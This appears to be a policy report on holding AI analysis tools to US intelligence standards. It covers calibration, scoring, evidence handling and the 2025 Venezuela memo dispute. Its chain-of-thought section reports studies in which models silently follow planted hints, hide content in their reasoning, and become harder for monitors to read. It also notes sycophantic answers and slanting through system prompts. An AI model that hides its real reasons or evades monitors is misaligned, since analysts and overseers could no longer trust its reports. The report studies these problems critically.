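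An AI tool that summarises reports from both countries has to identify which scale each report uses. A 42% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one, and the British term sounds more alarming. The tool should use the numerical ranges to convert between terms, and keep the original term where the reader may need it. British rules already require analysts to explain any probability wording that isn't on their scale, according to PHIA.

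The British system is clearer about confidence. Analysts rate it high, moderate or low using a common evaluation tool that covers the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. They also state what remains uncertain and, where appropriate, what would reduce the uncertainty. This addresses at least part of the complaint about the American levels and would give developers of AI tools something definite to build.

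### How models interpret probability words

A language model learns these words from ordinary writing, where "likely" has no official range. Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, asked several models what probability they attached to 17 such terms and compared the answers with an earlier survey of 123 people. People's answers differed significantly from GPT-4's on 12 of the terms and from the older GPT-3.5's on 11. For "likely", GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 percentage points. For "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even", the two medians were the same.

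GPT-4's answers also varied with the language of the question, and its median for "we doubt" differed by 40 points between English and Chinese. The translation may be partly responsible, because ERNIE-4, a model trained mainly on Chinese text, also differed from the survey of English speakers by 40 points on that phrase when asked in Chinese, its largest gap on any phrase. An agency that uses a tool to translate foreign officials' statements should check how it translates expressions of doubt.

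Tang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4 could choose words to describe the probabilities implied by data. In one question, it was given the heights of 20 specimens and had to say how likely it was that another from the same population would be below 99. Twelve of the 20 were, so "likely" is a reasonable answer. GPT-4 did much better than chance on questions like this, but it often chose the same word throughout a series of questions in which the probability rose. Asking it to reason step by step improved only one of the four measures of consistency.

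These models are now well out of date, and their scores are a poor guide to the models an agency would buy today. The tests are still useful because an agency can repeat them in an afternoon, using the ICD 203 terms and every language its analysts read. The 123 people are a poor standard for intelligence work because the tool should use "likely" for 55–80%, even if the public does not.

### Three ways to get a probability from a model

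The right word for a likelihood is useless if the probability behind it is wrong. Suppose an analyst wants to know the chance that a port will close within 30 days. She can ask the model for a percentage, read the probabilities it computes internally, or ask the same question many times and count the answers.

**Asking for a percentage** works with any tool. But the model writes "70%" as it writes any other text, and nothing forces the number to match how often such forecasts come true. The number may also change with the user's apparent opinion, as sycophantic answers do. Asking related questions can reveal inconsistent figures. If the model gives a 40% chance that a port will close within 30 days and a 35% chance that it will close within 60, at least one figure must be wrong, since a port that closes within 30 days has also closed within 60. Figures that pass this check are consistent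 but may still be inaccurate.

Before the model writes each token (a word or part of a word), it internally computes **token probabilities**, one for every token that could come next. If the analyst asks for a one-word answer and the model gives "yes" 63%, "no" 27% and everything else 10%, she can ignore the last 10% and divide 63 by 90 to get 70% for "yes".

This is the probability that the model will write "yes", which may differ from the probability that the port will close. In longer answers, the probability of the wording is no guide to the probability of the claim. If every token in a 20-token sentence has a 95% probability, the whole sentence has a probability of only 36% (0.95^20), mainly because the same claim can be phrased in many other ways. When a model writes out its reasoning before it answers, it may already have concluded that the port will close by the time it reaches the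 last word, so "yes" gets 99%, even if another attempt would have led to "no". Some vendors also do not let customers see these probabilities.

**Agreement across repeated answers** avoids both difficulties. The analyst asks the question 20 times, and if the model predicts closure 14 times, she takes 70% as its estimate. But MIT News' *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* explains that this measures only the model's confidence in its own answers, and a model can be confidently wrong. If its training text contains a popular error, it may repeat that error every time.

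Agreement can also be high for a harmless reason. A model that consistently puts the chance of closure at 60% should answer "yes" every time someone asks whether closure is likely. The analyst would see 100% agreement and might report that closure is almost certain, even though the model's estimate is only 60%.

*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes asking other models the same question as well. It found that when one model keeps giving the same answer, different models disagree more if that answer is wrong than if it is right. The method needs only the models' written answers, so an agency could use it with tools that keep their internal numbers secret. It should work less well when all the models learned the same mistake from the same text.

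An agency can also use a tool's track record to correct its percentages. If events the tool rates 90% likely happen 80% of the time, the software can show 80% instead. This works with any of the three methods for producing the original number, as long as the agency tracks outcomes and the new questions resemble the old ones.

### Keeping score

The usual way to score probability forecasts is the Brier score. For each event, take the stated probability, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. The score is the average over all the events:

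Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose two tools each forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. The cautious tool gives each event a 50% chance. It is off by 0.5 every time, so its score is 0.5², or 0.25.

The bolder tool says 90% for five of the events, of which four happen, and 10% for the other five, of which one happens. It is off by 0.1 on eight events and by 0.9 on two:

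(8 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.81) ÷ 10 = 1.70 ÷ 10 = 0.17

The bolder tool scores better, although the cautious one is perfectly calibrated. Half of the events to which the cautious tool gave a 50% chance happened. The bolder tool was overconfident, since its 90% events happened 80% of the time and its 10% events happened 20% of the time. If it had given those events 80% and 20%, it would have scored 0.16. Its overconfidence therefore worsened its score by 0.01, while its ability to tell the two groups of events apart improved its score by 0.09 relative to the cautious tool.

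The score also rewards forecasters for saying what they think. If a forecaster believes that the chance of an event is *p* but states *q*, the score she should expect is:

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

She cannot change the first term, which is the uncertainty in the event itself. The second is zero only when she states her real belief. If she believes 70%, saying 50% to be safe worsens her expected score from 0.21 to 0.25, and saying 95% to sound decisive worsens it to about 0.27.

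This is why rule e(8), on accurate judgements, also forbids avoiding hard calls. An analyst who always writes "roughly even chance" can never be badly wrong, and one who writes that the port "could" close can never be wrong at all. Under the rule, analysts should state the likelihood, timing and nature of what they expect. An agency can calculate a Brier score for "The port is likely to close by 30 June", at least if it also defines what counts as closed, but not for "The port could close".

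The approved words are precise enough for scoring. If a reviewer treats every "likely" as 67.5%, the middle of its band, an analyst who meant 78% scores about 0.01 worse on average. An agency that wanted more detail could have its tool store the exact number and print only the word.

A developer worried about confabulation could easily make a tool worse under e(8) by adding "may" and "it is possible that" to every sentence. This would reduce the number of false statements but leave the customer with nothing to use. When a tool has little evidence, it should still give the rate at which such events happen as its estimate and explain that it has nothing better. Right-or-wrong grading encourages models to guess, but a tool trained on the Brier score would not improve its expected score by understating or overstating its uncertainty.

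### Whether training on approval spoils calibration

Raters who favour firm answers teach a model to sound firm. They may also teach it to state higher percentages, since "90%" sounds more expert than "60%".

Token probabilities can suffer even if the raters are perfect. Suppose a model faces many similar questions, writes answer A 70% of the time, and A is right 70% of the time. Its token probability is calibrated. Now raters give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. On average A earns 0.7 and B earns 0.3, a gap of 0.4. Under the formula for preference training given earlier, with the developer pushing at β = 5, the odds of writing A rise from 2.3 to 1 to about 17 to 1:

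(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × e^(5 × 0.4) ≈ 17

The model now writes A about 95% of the time. It is right more often than before, as the developer wanted, but A is still the right answer in only 70% of cases. Anyone who reads the token probability as a forecast will overestimate the chance that A is right by about 25 percentage points.

OpenAI measured something like this in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the average gap between token probability and accuracy was 0.7 percentage points before this kind of training and 7.4 points after it. These figures cover one old model and one of the three methods, so they don't prove that a current model's stated percentages are equally far off.

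A developer could avoid the damage by asking for percentages during training and scoring them with the Brier formula, which would reward the model for admitting doubt when doubt is justified. An agency cannot see how a vendor trained its model, but it can ask for calibration results from the finished version. It can also ask that those results be based on the percentages the model writes, because its analysts will see those and not the token probabilities.

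### Rare events

Developers usually test calibration on exam questions or large sets of forecasts, so an agency cannot assume that a good result will hold for questions about coups and invasions. Calibration is an average over a particular set of questions. Suppose a tool answers 100 questions, gives each answer a 70% chance of being right, and gets 70 right. Half the questions are about trade statistics, and it gets 45 of them right. The other half are about a secretive regime, which probably interests the analyst more, and it gets 25 right. The tool is perfectly calibrated overall, but it is too cautious about trade and too sure about the regime.

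Forecasts of rare events are also hard to check because so few of the events happen. Suppose a tool gives each of 50 countries a 2% chance of a coup this year, which implies one coup on average. If the real chance were 4% each, there would still be a 40% chance of seeing one coup or none. Telling the two rates apart reliably would take about 500 independent forecasts, or ten years' worth, and no vendor will keep the same model for that long.

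The Brier score is not much help here unless the reader knows what to compare it with. The table shows three sets of forecasts for a year in which one of the 50 countries has a coup.

| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for every country | 0.0200 |
| 2% for every country | 0.0196 |
| 50% for two countries, including the one with the coup, and 0% for the rest | 0.0100 |

All three scores look much better than the 0.17 in the earlier example because most countries do not have a coup in most years. The first forecaster ruled out something that then happened, yet scored almost as well as the second. Only the third gave a customer any warning. A vendor that advertises a score of 0.02 on political violence may therefore be selling a tool that never predicts violence.

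Testing on past events is quicker, but the model's training data may include the outcomes, so a model that "forecasts" a coup from three years ago could be recalling it. The agency would have to use events from after the model's training data ends and block the tool's search system from finding later articles.

Forecasts can also change what happens. A tool might give an 80% chance of an attack on a base. If the commander then reinforces the base and the enemy doesn't attack, the forecast will score badly, even though it may have been the tool's most useful of the year. Human analysts have the same problem with warnings, and no scoring formula solves it.

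An agency's best option may be to score its tools on frequent events that resemble the rare ones, such as whether a warship leaves port this week or a ministry replaces its deputy head this month. It could gather hundreds of results in a season and break them down by region and subject. These would show whether a tool's 70% estimates are reliable for ordinary events in a given country, but not whether its 3% estimate for a war is reliable. An analyst who passes on the 3% figure should tell the customer, in a separate sentence, that confidence in it is low.

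## Separating evidence from judgement and testing alternatives

To dispute an estimate that an attack is 70% likely, a customer needs to know what somebody saw, what the analyst assumed and what else could explain the same facts. Rule e(3) covers separating information, assumptions and judgements, e(4) covers alternatives, and e(7) covers changes of view.

ODNI defines assumptions as suppositions that frame or support an argument, and judgements as conclusions drawn from information, analysis and assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption when the argument depends on it or when it fills an important gap. In the Iraq case, the attempt to buy aluminium tubes was information, and the conclusion that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme was a judgement. An assumption about what such tubes were for connected the two, and the Energy Department's specialists disputed it.

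According to the directive, alternatives matter most when uncertainty is large or an unlikely event would have serious effects. Under e(7), a product should explain what new information or different reasoning led to its judgement, without boilerplate. A daily report need only mention changes in its judgements.

### McMahon's surveillance case

McMahon, who wanted to amend ICD 203 to cover AI, based his criteria for e(3) and e(4) on a hypothetical surveillance team following an espionage suspect. The team reports that the suspect drove through red lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. If an AI tool summarises this as "drove evasively", it replaces three observations with a claim about the suspect's motives.

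The table applies McMahon's criteria to this case. He supplied the driving details and the later correction about the driver, but the other examples are not his.

| Rule | Criterion | What the tool would have to do |
|---|---|---|
| e(3) | Replicability | Cite the team's report so that the analyst can find it and recreate the finding |
| e(3) | Fidelity to the source | Mark which words come directly from the report |
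| e(3) | Avoiding characterization | Be able to list the red lights and the one-way street without calling the driving evasive |
| e(3) | Context for characterization | If it suggests counter-surveillance, cite a source that describes such behaviour |
| e(3) | Consistent but updated | Keep its assumptions coherent, and revise its findings if a later report shows that someone else was driving |
| e(3) | Following the format | Keep information, assumptions and judgement apart, as the prompt asks |
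| e(3) and e(4) | Making sense | Give a judgement and alternatives that are plausible, such as that he was drunk |
| e(4) | Meeting the e(3) criteria | Treat each alternative with the same care as the main judgement |
| e(4) | Strengths and weaknesses | Explain why the alternative was less persuasive |

McMahon chose these two rules because an evaluator could test them with a simple tool and a sample set of documents. To keep the test simple, he left out parts of e(4), such as the signs that would point to an alternative. He refers to a "recommended experiment" but reports no results, so his paper does not show whether any tool meets the criteria.

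Software could score some of these criteria by matching quotations against the report. A person would have to score the others, and even a person can find it hard to separate information from characterization. For example, if the surveillance team wrote that the subject "drove evasively", a tool that quotes the phrase is faithful to its source, but the phrase is still the team's judgement. The tool should attribute it to the team and point out if the report gives no driving details to support it.

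### Why a tidy layout is not enough

A model can easily learn to write under the headings "Information", "Assumptions" and "Judgement" without basing its judgement on the information. It might settle on counter-surveillance because the analyst's question called the driver "the spy", then list the red lights as its reason. Faithful reasoning meets a standard that McMahon cites from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, under which an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output.

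Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways a chain of thought can mislead a reader.

- **Reasons added afterwards.** The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Researchers look for this by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it.
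- **Words as scaffolding.** The model needs the extra computation that comes with writing more text, but the text does not describe that computation. Researchers alter or remove parts of the reasoning to see whether the answer gets worse.
- **Hidden content.** The exact choice of words carries information that a reader cannot see. Researchers paraphrase the reasoning and check whether performance drops.

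No single test detects all three, so Davies and Bearman want developers to publish results from a set of tests.

### What the hint experiments found

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran a planted-hint test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions without a hint, then again with each of six hints pointing to the same wrong answer, for a total of 41,832 runs. When a model switched to the hinted answer, Young had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint. The main comparison excludes one hint that only reordered the options.

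| Hint | Answers that switched | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 3,232 | 79.4% |

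The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did little to predict its score.

The top two rows are the worrying ones for intelligence work, because a professor's opinion is much like a branch chief's and an earlier answer is much like an agency's published position. The models' reasoning omitted these influences more often than it omitted a stolen answer key. A reviewer who reads the reasoning for signs of flattery will therefore miss many cases.

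The percentages are uncertain. Young also used a cruder method, which searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models. This method gave 82.6% overall, and 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. The most likely explanation is that the models nearly always mentioned the professor but often wrote as if they had reached the answer on their own. Some switches may also be due to chance, since Young compared one run with the hint to one run without it. This would distort the top row most, because that hint changed the fewest answers.

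An earlier study by Chen and colleagues, which Young followed, found that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time, compared with 74.8% in Young's test. To explain the difference, Young suggests that his hints were worded more explicitly, that his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed between the two studies.

His most useful finding for an agency may be that the models often mentioned the hint in their reasoning but left it out of their answers. By a keyword count, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Analysts will mostly read the answer and paste it into their drafts.

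Researchers dispute what these tests measure. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), which tested small models, argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That seems a fair point about the word "faithful", since any explanation leaves something out. But under e(3), the customer needs to know if the chief's opinion decided the answer, so reasoning that omits this is inadequate even if researchers call it faithful.

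Written reasoning can also be wrong when the answer is right. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) found this in school-level arithmetic, where models trained with mismatched reasoning lost accuracy only on large problems. It also cites evidence that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when a task requires written reasoning. An agency can therefore probably learn more from a model's reasoning on a hard question than on an easy one.

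### Whether the newest models are easier to read

On balance, AI models' written reasoning seems to have become harder to read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its written reasoning than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and includes incriminating information less often. Davies and Bearman add that Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models, and that Google DeepMind finds Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, though still legible. The evidence is mixed, because Anthropic's own tests found less unfaithful reasoning in its more powerful models.

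Part of the worry about Astra is its reported design, which would let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI has not definitively confirmed this. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared other companies would copy the technique and take it further.

Most of these measurements test whether a monitor could catch a model misbehaving, not whether an analyst can see why it predicts an attack. Still, an agency that relied on reading the model's reasoning could find this method less useful with each new model. Removing one report at a time is a better check. If the tool's explanation cites the red lights as decisive, but its judgement stays the same without them, the stated reason was at least not necessary.

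Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give governments and other qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning, which vendors can be reluctant to share. An intelligence agency could ask for this access in its contract.

### Using a model to weigh rival hypotheses

An agency can also have the model work through a procedure that people can check. *Increasing AI Explainability by LLM Driven Standard Processes* (2025) proposes this for methods that produce scores or tables, because a reviewer can examine the entries even if the model's internal reasoning is hidden.

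The best-known procedure of this kind in intelligence is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. The analyst lists the possible explanations, lists the evidence, and marks each item as consistent or inconsistent with each explanation. She then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it. The table applies this procedure to the surveillance case and adds two more facts.

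| Evidence | Checking for followers | Drunk | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove through red lights | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Went the wrong way down a one-way street | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Stopped at the side of the road | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| Has lived two streets away for ten years | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| Walked steadily to a shop afterwards | Consistent | Inconsistent | Consistent |

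The first three rows could be cited as support for counter-surveillance, but they fit every explanation equally well, so they barely help to choose between them and the choice depends on the last two rows.

A developer can automate this in stages. The software prompts the model for hypotheses, then for the evidence for and against each one, then for a score in every cell, and gives the finished table to the analyst. The model can suggest explanations or evidence she had missed, the sort of help IARPA's REASON programme set out to fund.

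However, the method can only rank the explanations on the list, and all three in the table assume that the suspect was driving. If somebody else was driving, as McMahon later reported, the table is useless. Counting inconsistencies also ignores how common each explanation is to begin with, and it counts one source twice if two reports repeat the same story.

The scores themselves may be inconsistent with each other. *CritLens* (2026) looked at a different method, in which a model compares criteria in pairs. If price matters twice as much as location, and location three times as much as size, price should matter about six times as much as size. Only 57.3% of the model-generated tables met the study's consistency requirements. The rate may differ for competing hypotheses, but the result is a good reason to check.

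Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, built a system that gives the analyst more control. It breaks documents into claims, evidence, the rules that connect them, and rebuttals, and maps these for both the analyst and the model to use. In the surveillance case, the connecting rule would be that people who drive like this are usually checking for followers. An analyst could accept every fact and reject that rule. The model can propose changes to the map, but a person must accept them before they take effect. Vink and colleagues worked through an intelligence scenario, but the four experts who tried the system came from consulting, product development, law and immunology.

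### Tests against human analysts

No public test seems to have compared a model's analysis of competing hypotheses with one by intelligence analysts. *Before the Action* (2026), a benchmark of how well models generate hypotheses, includes the method alongside others such as brainstorming, but its evaluators compare sets of model output with each other.

Even if a good comparison showed that a model uses the method as well as an analyst does, the model might only have matched her at filling in a table, because the method has not been shown to work when people use it. Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, point out that several countries' intelligence agencies promote it although it has had little empirical testing. Earlier tests also gave people numerical evidence and treated it as perfectly accurate, which no agent's report is.

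The nearest comparison with people comes from risk analysis, where *Beyond Words* (2024) compared versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with human experts. The models were about as accurate as the experts, though all but one version scored slightly lower. They found more of the known risks, and so probably raised more false alarms too. The experts took about three hours per analysis. The models took 21 minutes at most, but people then needed 38 minutes on average to review an analysis. These models are now very old, and newer ones would presumably do better.

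*SMARTBOOK* (Gangi Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) tested a task closer to an analyst's daily work, drafting situation reports from news articles. The system's drafts give several claims under each question, with links to the sources. An expert analyst who edited them removed less than 2.5% of the text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. This suggests that the drafts were good, but it does not show that the analyst would have written the same report.

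### Different answers to the same question

Air University notes in its research question about ICD 203 that identical inputs can produce different outputs. This happens mainly because the software picks each word at random according to the model's probabilities. A different early word, such as "probably" instead of "possibly", can change the rest of the answer.

Suppose that in 70% of runs a tool's output is that a convoy is preparing an attack, and in the other 30% that it is carrying supplies. Two analysts who each ask once will get conflicting answers 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If they ask a week apart, conflicting answers will look like a change in judgement. Under e(7), a change should come from new information or different reasoning, but this one would come only from variation between runs.

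A new version of the model can cause the same confusion. Before an analyst reports a change, the software should run both the old and new models on both the old and new reports. The figures below show the chance that a brigade will move, and are invented for illustration.

| | March reports | April reports |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 60% | 65% |

The estimate rose from 40% in March to 65% in April, but 20 of those 25 points came from the new model. An analyst who saw only the two estimates would naturally tell her customer that a move had become much more likely. The agency can check how much of a change comes from the model only if it can still run the old one, so it needs either a copy or a promise from the vendor to keep it available.

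Developers can make a tool more repeatable by having it always pick the most probable word. This hides the problem without solving it, because a trivial change in the question may still produce the other answer. This setting also makes a second weakness worse.

### Convergence on the common interpretation

A language model learns from what people have written, so it tends to give the usual explanation of an event. That explanation is often right, but an agency wants e(4) followed for the cases where it's wrong, and a model has probably seen little text about those.

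Suppose a model interprets some troop movements as an exercise in 80% of runs and as preparation for an attack in 20%. If 50 analysts across the agencies each ask it once, about ten will get the attack interpretation, and some of them may pursue it. If the developer sets the model to always give its most likely answer, all 50 will get "exercise". They may then take their colleagues' agreement as confirmation, even though they all consulted the same model.

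Convergence could also leave agencies with fewer differences to report under e(7). The two sides in the dispute over Iraq's aluminum tubes might not have disagreed if both had started from the same AI draft. A tool could reduce this risk by showing how often each reading came up across many runs, so that all 50 analysts see the 20% reading.

### Whether several models help

An agency could also ask several models from different vendors the same question. How much this helps depends on whether the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get 80% of yes-or-no questions right.

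| How the models' errors are related | Majority is right | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 98% |
| Shared on half the questions, independent on the rest | 85% | 86% |
| Always shared | 80% | 80% |

Unanimous agreement among the models would be strong evidence if their errors were independent. If they share their answers on half the questions, it is only slightly stronger evidence than one model's answer. In the second case, an analyst who assumed independence would put the chance that a unanimous answer is wrong at 2%, when it is actually 14%.

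The evidence suggests that models share some of their errors. The cross-model check described earlier works because they do not always make the same ones. But in Allen and Peterson's hospital experiment, leading models from all four companies gave answers that fit the user's hopes, so adding vendors would not have helped. Shared training text can cause common errors. Shared search software can too, because if it gives every model the same reports, they all lack whatever it left out.

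An agency can measure how often two models err together by testing them on questions with known answers. If each model is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on 12%, each model errs in 60% of the cases where the other does, and their agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is right. The test should use the kinds of questions the agency works on and the search software its analysts use.

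Disagreement between models is more useful to an analyst than agreement, because she can use it to decide where to look. The software should therefore show her the minority answer and the evidence for it, rather than reduce three answers to a vote. She can also write down her own hypotheses before she opens the tool, which takes a few minutes and gives her at least one list that no model has influenced.

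## Who decides what counts as objective

An AI tool can ignore its user's opinion and still be biased, because its maker or the agency that bought it may have shaped it to favour an official line. They could do this through training, the system prompt (standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation), or the choice of documents the tool can search. A test for flattery will not detect a fixed slant, because the tool's answer does not depend on the user's opinion.

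In the invented example below, the evidence supports a 20% chance that a foreign government directs a criminal gang.

| Tool | Answer to a user who believes it | Answer to a user who doubts it | Gap between users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 20% | 20% | 0 points |
| Flattering | 45% | 10% | 35 points |
| Slanted | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

The slanted tool does as well on the flattery test as the accurate one, although its answers are the furthest from the evidence. Analysts would also find it harder to catch than the flattering tool. Two colleagues who compare answers will soon see that the flattering tool gave them different ones, but the slanted tool gave them both 60%, which looks like confirmation.

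To identify a slanted answer, someone has to decide what the unslanted answer is, and the officials with the most power to decide may have a policy that depends on that answer. Intelligence agencies had such a dispute over a real gang in 2025, though AI played no known part in it.

### The Venezuela memo

On 15 March 2025, President Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act to deport people accused of belonging to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Act covers citizens of a country that is at war with the United States or invading it, so it mattered legally whether Venezuela's government was directing the gang. In February, the National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts within ODNI who write assessments on behalf of all the agencies, had concluded that the government was not directing it.

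*What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request to Revise the NIC's Intelligence Assessment*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses press reports to reconstruct what followed. On 24 March, Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard, told the council's chair to "rethink" the assessment. He argued that sending gang members to the United States was a hostile act even if Venezuela's government wasn't directing them, and wanted a new version reflecting "basic common sense" within the week. On 3 April he reportedly wrote that the memo needed rewriting "so this document is not used against the DNI or POTUS".

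The council issued a second memo on 7 April and kept its main judgement. The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) describes a gang of small, loosely organised cells and calls it "highly unlikely" that they coordinate large-scale migrant smuggling. Venezuela's government cleared the gang out of its prison base in 2023, though low-level officials may have helped its leaders escape. The FBI agreed with the main assessment but dissented in part, because its analysts thought some Venezuelan officials helped gang members migrate and used them as proxies abroad. This view rested on interviews with detained migrants, which the other agencies discounted because the detainees had reasons to offer incriminating stories.

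ODNI released a redacted copy of the assessment on 5 May under the Freedom of Information Act. It had vigorously disputed an earlier Washington Post report on the assessment, according to the Post's story on the release, which the Daily Herald carried. Later that month Gabbard removed the council's acting chair and his deputy, and ODNI accused both of politicizing intelligence.

The administration says the analysts were the biased party. ODNI called the New York Times story about Joe Kent's emails "false and fabricated". The American Spectator's *US Intelligence Downplays Maduro Partnership With Tren De Aragua* argues that the memo played down the government's links to the gang and undermined the deportations. If analysts did slant their judgement to obstruct a policy, they broke standard b, as they would have by slanting it to help. This charge is hard to sustain because the memo includes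 half a page on how analysts weighed the disputed interviews and lists signs that would change their minds, though even a well-argued memo cannot establish its writers' motives.

Critics see an attempt to bend the analysis to fit the policy. CSIS allows for a more innocent explanation, that Joe Kent wanted the memo to take account of new interviews that had come in since February. Officials often ask analysts to look again, and that is usually healthy. But if the leak is accurate, the reason given in the April email for rewriting the memo had nothing to do with whether it was right. The FBI's dissent also cites supporting reports from February 2024, more than a year before the request, although the redacted passages may refer to newer ones. CSIS thinks the truth is somewhere between the two accounts, but finds the accusation against the council's leaders extremely difficult to believe.

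The dispute continued in court, where the government relied heavily on an FBI assessment to defend the deportations on appeal and did not submit the council's memo. The ACLU's *Petitioners-Appellants' Opposed Motion for Leave to Supplement the Record* (2025) asked the judges to admit the memo, and the government opposed the request. Without the memo, the judges could have read an accurate account of the FBI's views without learning that most other agencies disagreed.

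### What the ombuds could do

The ODNI ombuds is the director's principal adviser on safeguarding objectivity. The council's analysts could have taken Joe Kent's emails to the ombuds, who could have opened an inquiry. The ombuds would then have been advising the director, Gabbard, about the conduct of Kent, her chief of staff.

CSIS mentions the ombuds only as one of several bodies that could look into the matter, along with inspectors general and the two congressional intelligence committees. The ombuds works in confidence, so the office may have acted even though there is no public finding. Confidentiality makes it safer for analysts to raise concerns, but it also makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the office works.

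In this case, the council's analysts refused to change their main judgement. An official who wanted the same rewrite from an AI tool might only need to add a line to its system prompt, such as "treat a government's failure to stop a gang as evidence that it directs the gang". The tool might comply without objecting, and every later draft would then lean the same way. Analysts who never saw the instruction would not know to complain about it.

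### The order on "woke AI"

The government already has rules on bias in the models it buys. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order Trump signed on 23 July 2025, tells agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles.

The first, "truth-seeking", requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, "ideological neutrality", requires models to be nonpartisan and not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts them or can readily see them.

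Truth-seeking overlaps with much of ICD 203, and an agency could adopt it without changing how its analysts work. Ideological neutrality matches standards a and b less closely.

| | ICD 203, standards a and b | Executive order, ideological neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Analysts | Developers, with agencies enforcing it through contracts |
| What must not shape the answer | Any audience, agenda or policy view | Partisan or ideological judgements, with one ideology named |
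| Exceptions | None | Judgements that the user prompts or can readily see |
| Contrary views | Analysts must consider them | Not mentioned |

Standard b forbids judgements influenced by "the force of preference for a particular policy", including the policies of the government in office. The order doesn't mention judgements that favour the government's policies, though its wording could cover them if a court or contracting officer considered them partisan. Its exception for judgements that the user prompts also suits intelligence work poorly. A tool that gave a partisan answer because its user had hinted at wanting one might comply with the order, but an analyst who did the same for a customer would break standard b.

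### What vendors must show

Russell Vought, director of the White House budget office, issued guidance on the order on 11 December 2025 in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*. It repeats the two principles but drops the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask every vendor of a language model for four things:

- its acceptable use policy
- a summary of how the developer trained and tested the model
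- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that break the principles

Under the guidance, an agency that wants more can ask for the system prompt, details of content filters, changes made to satisfy foreign governments, and the results of bias tests, such as tests that use pairs of prompts on political topics. These requests are optional, so an agency can buy a model without seeing its system prompt or any test for political slant. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract, and under the order it charges the vendor for removing the model. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

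Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts, which agencies have to amend only where practicable.

Most tools intelligence analysts use are exempt. The order told the budget office to make exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence activities. Vought's guidance exempts these systems but encourages agencies to follow it where practicable.

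Other rules have partly filled the gap. On 9 January, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, issued a strategy that, according to Defense One (2026), bars models whose ideological "tuning" interferes with "objectively truthful responses". Half of the 18 intelligence agencies belong to that department. The strategy also called for benchmarks of "model objectivity" within 90 days, to serve as a primary criterion for buying AI. A critic quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader* called the deadline unrealistic for such a difficult problem. In June 2026, the White House applied a similar rule to all national security agencies. NSPM-11 forbids them to develop or use AI that would "embed ideological bias", but doesn't define the term. It also tells them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies.

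Congress has addressed the opposite danger, that officials might order a slant. ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a public archive of AI laws, summarises one provision as prohibiting intelligence officers from telling vendors to alter a model "to favor a particular viewpoint". The law is weaker than that summary because it only bars reading certain new AI provisions as authorising such an order, so an officer would need authority from another source. It also covers only instructions to vendors, so an agency could still write a slanted system prompt itself.

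### Whether such rules remove bias or invite it

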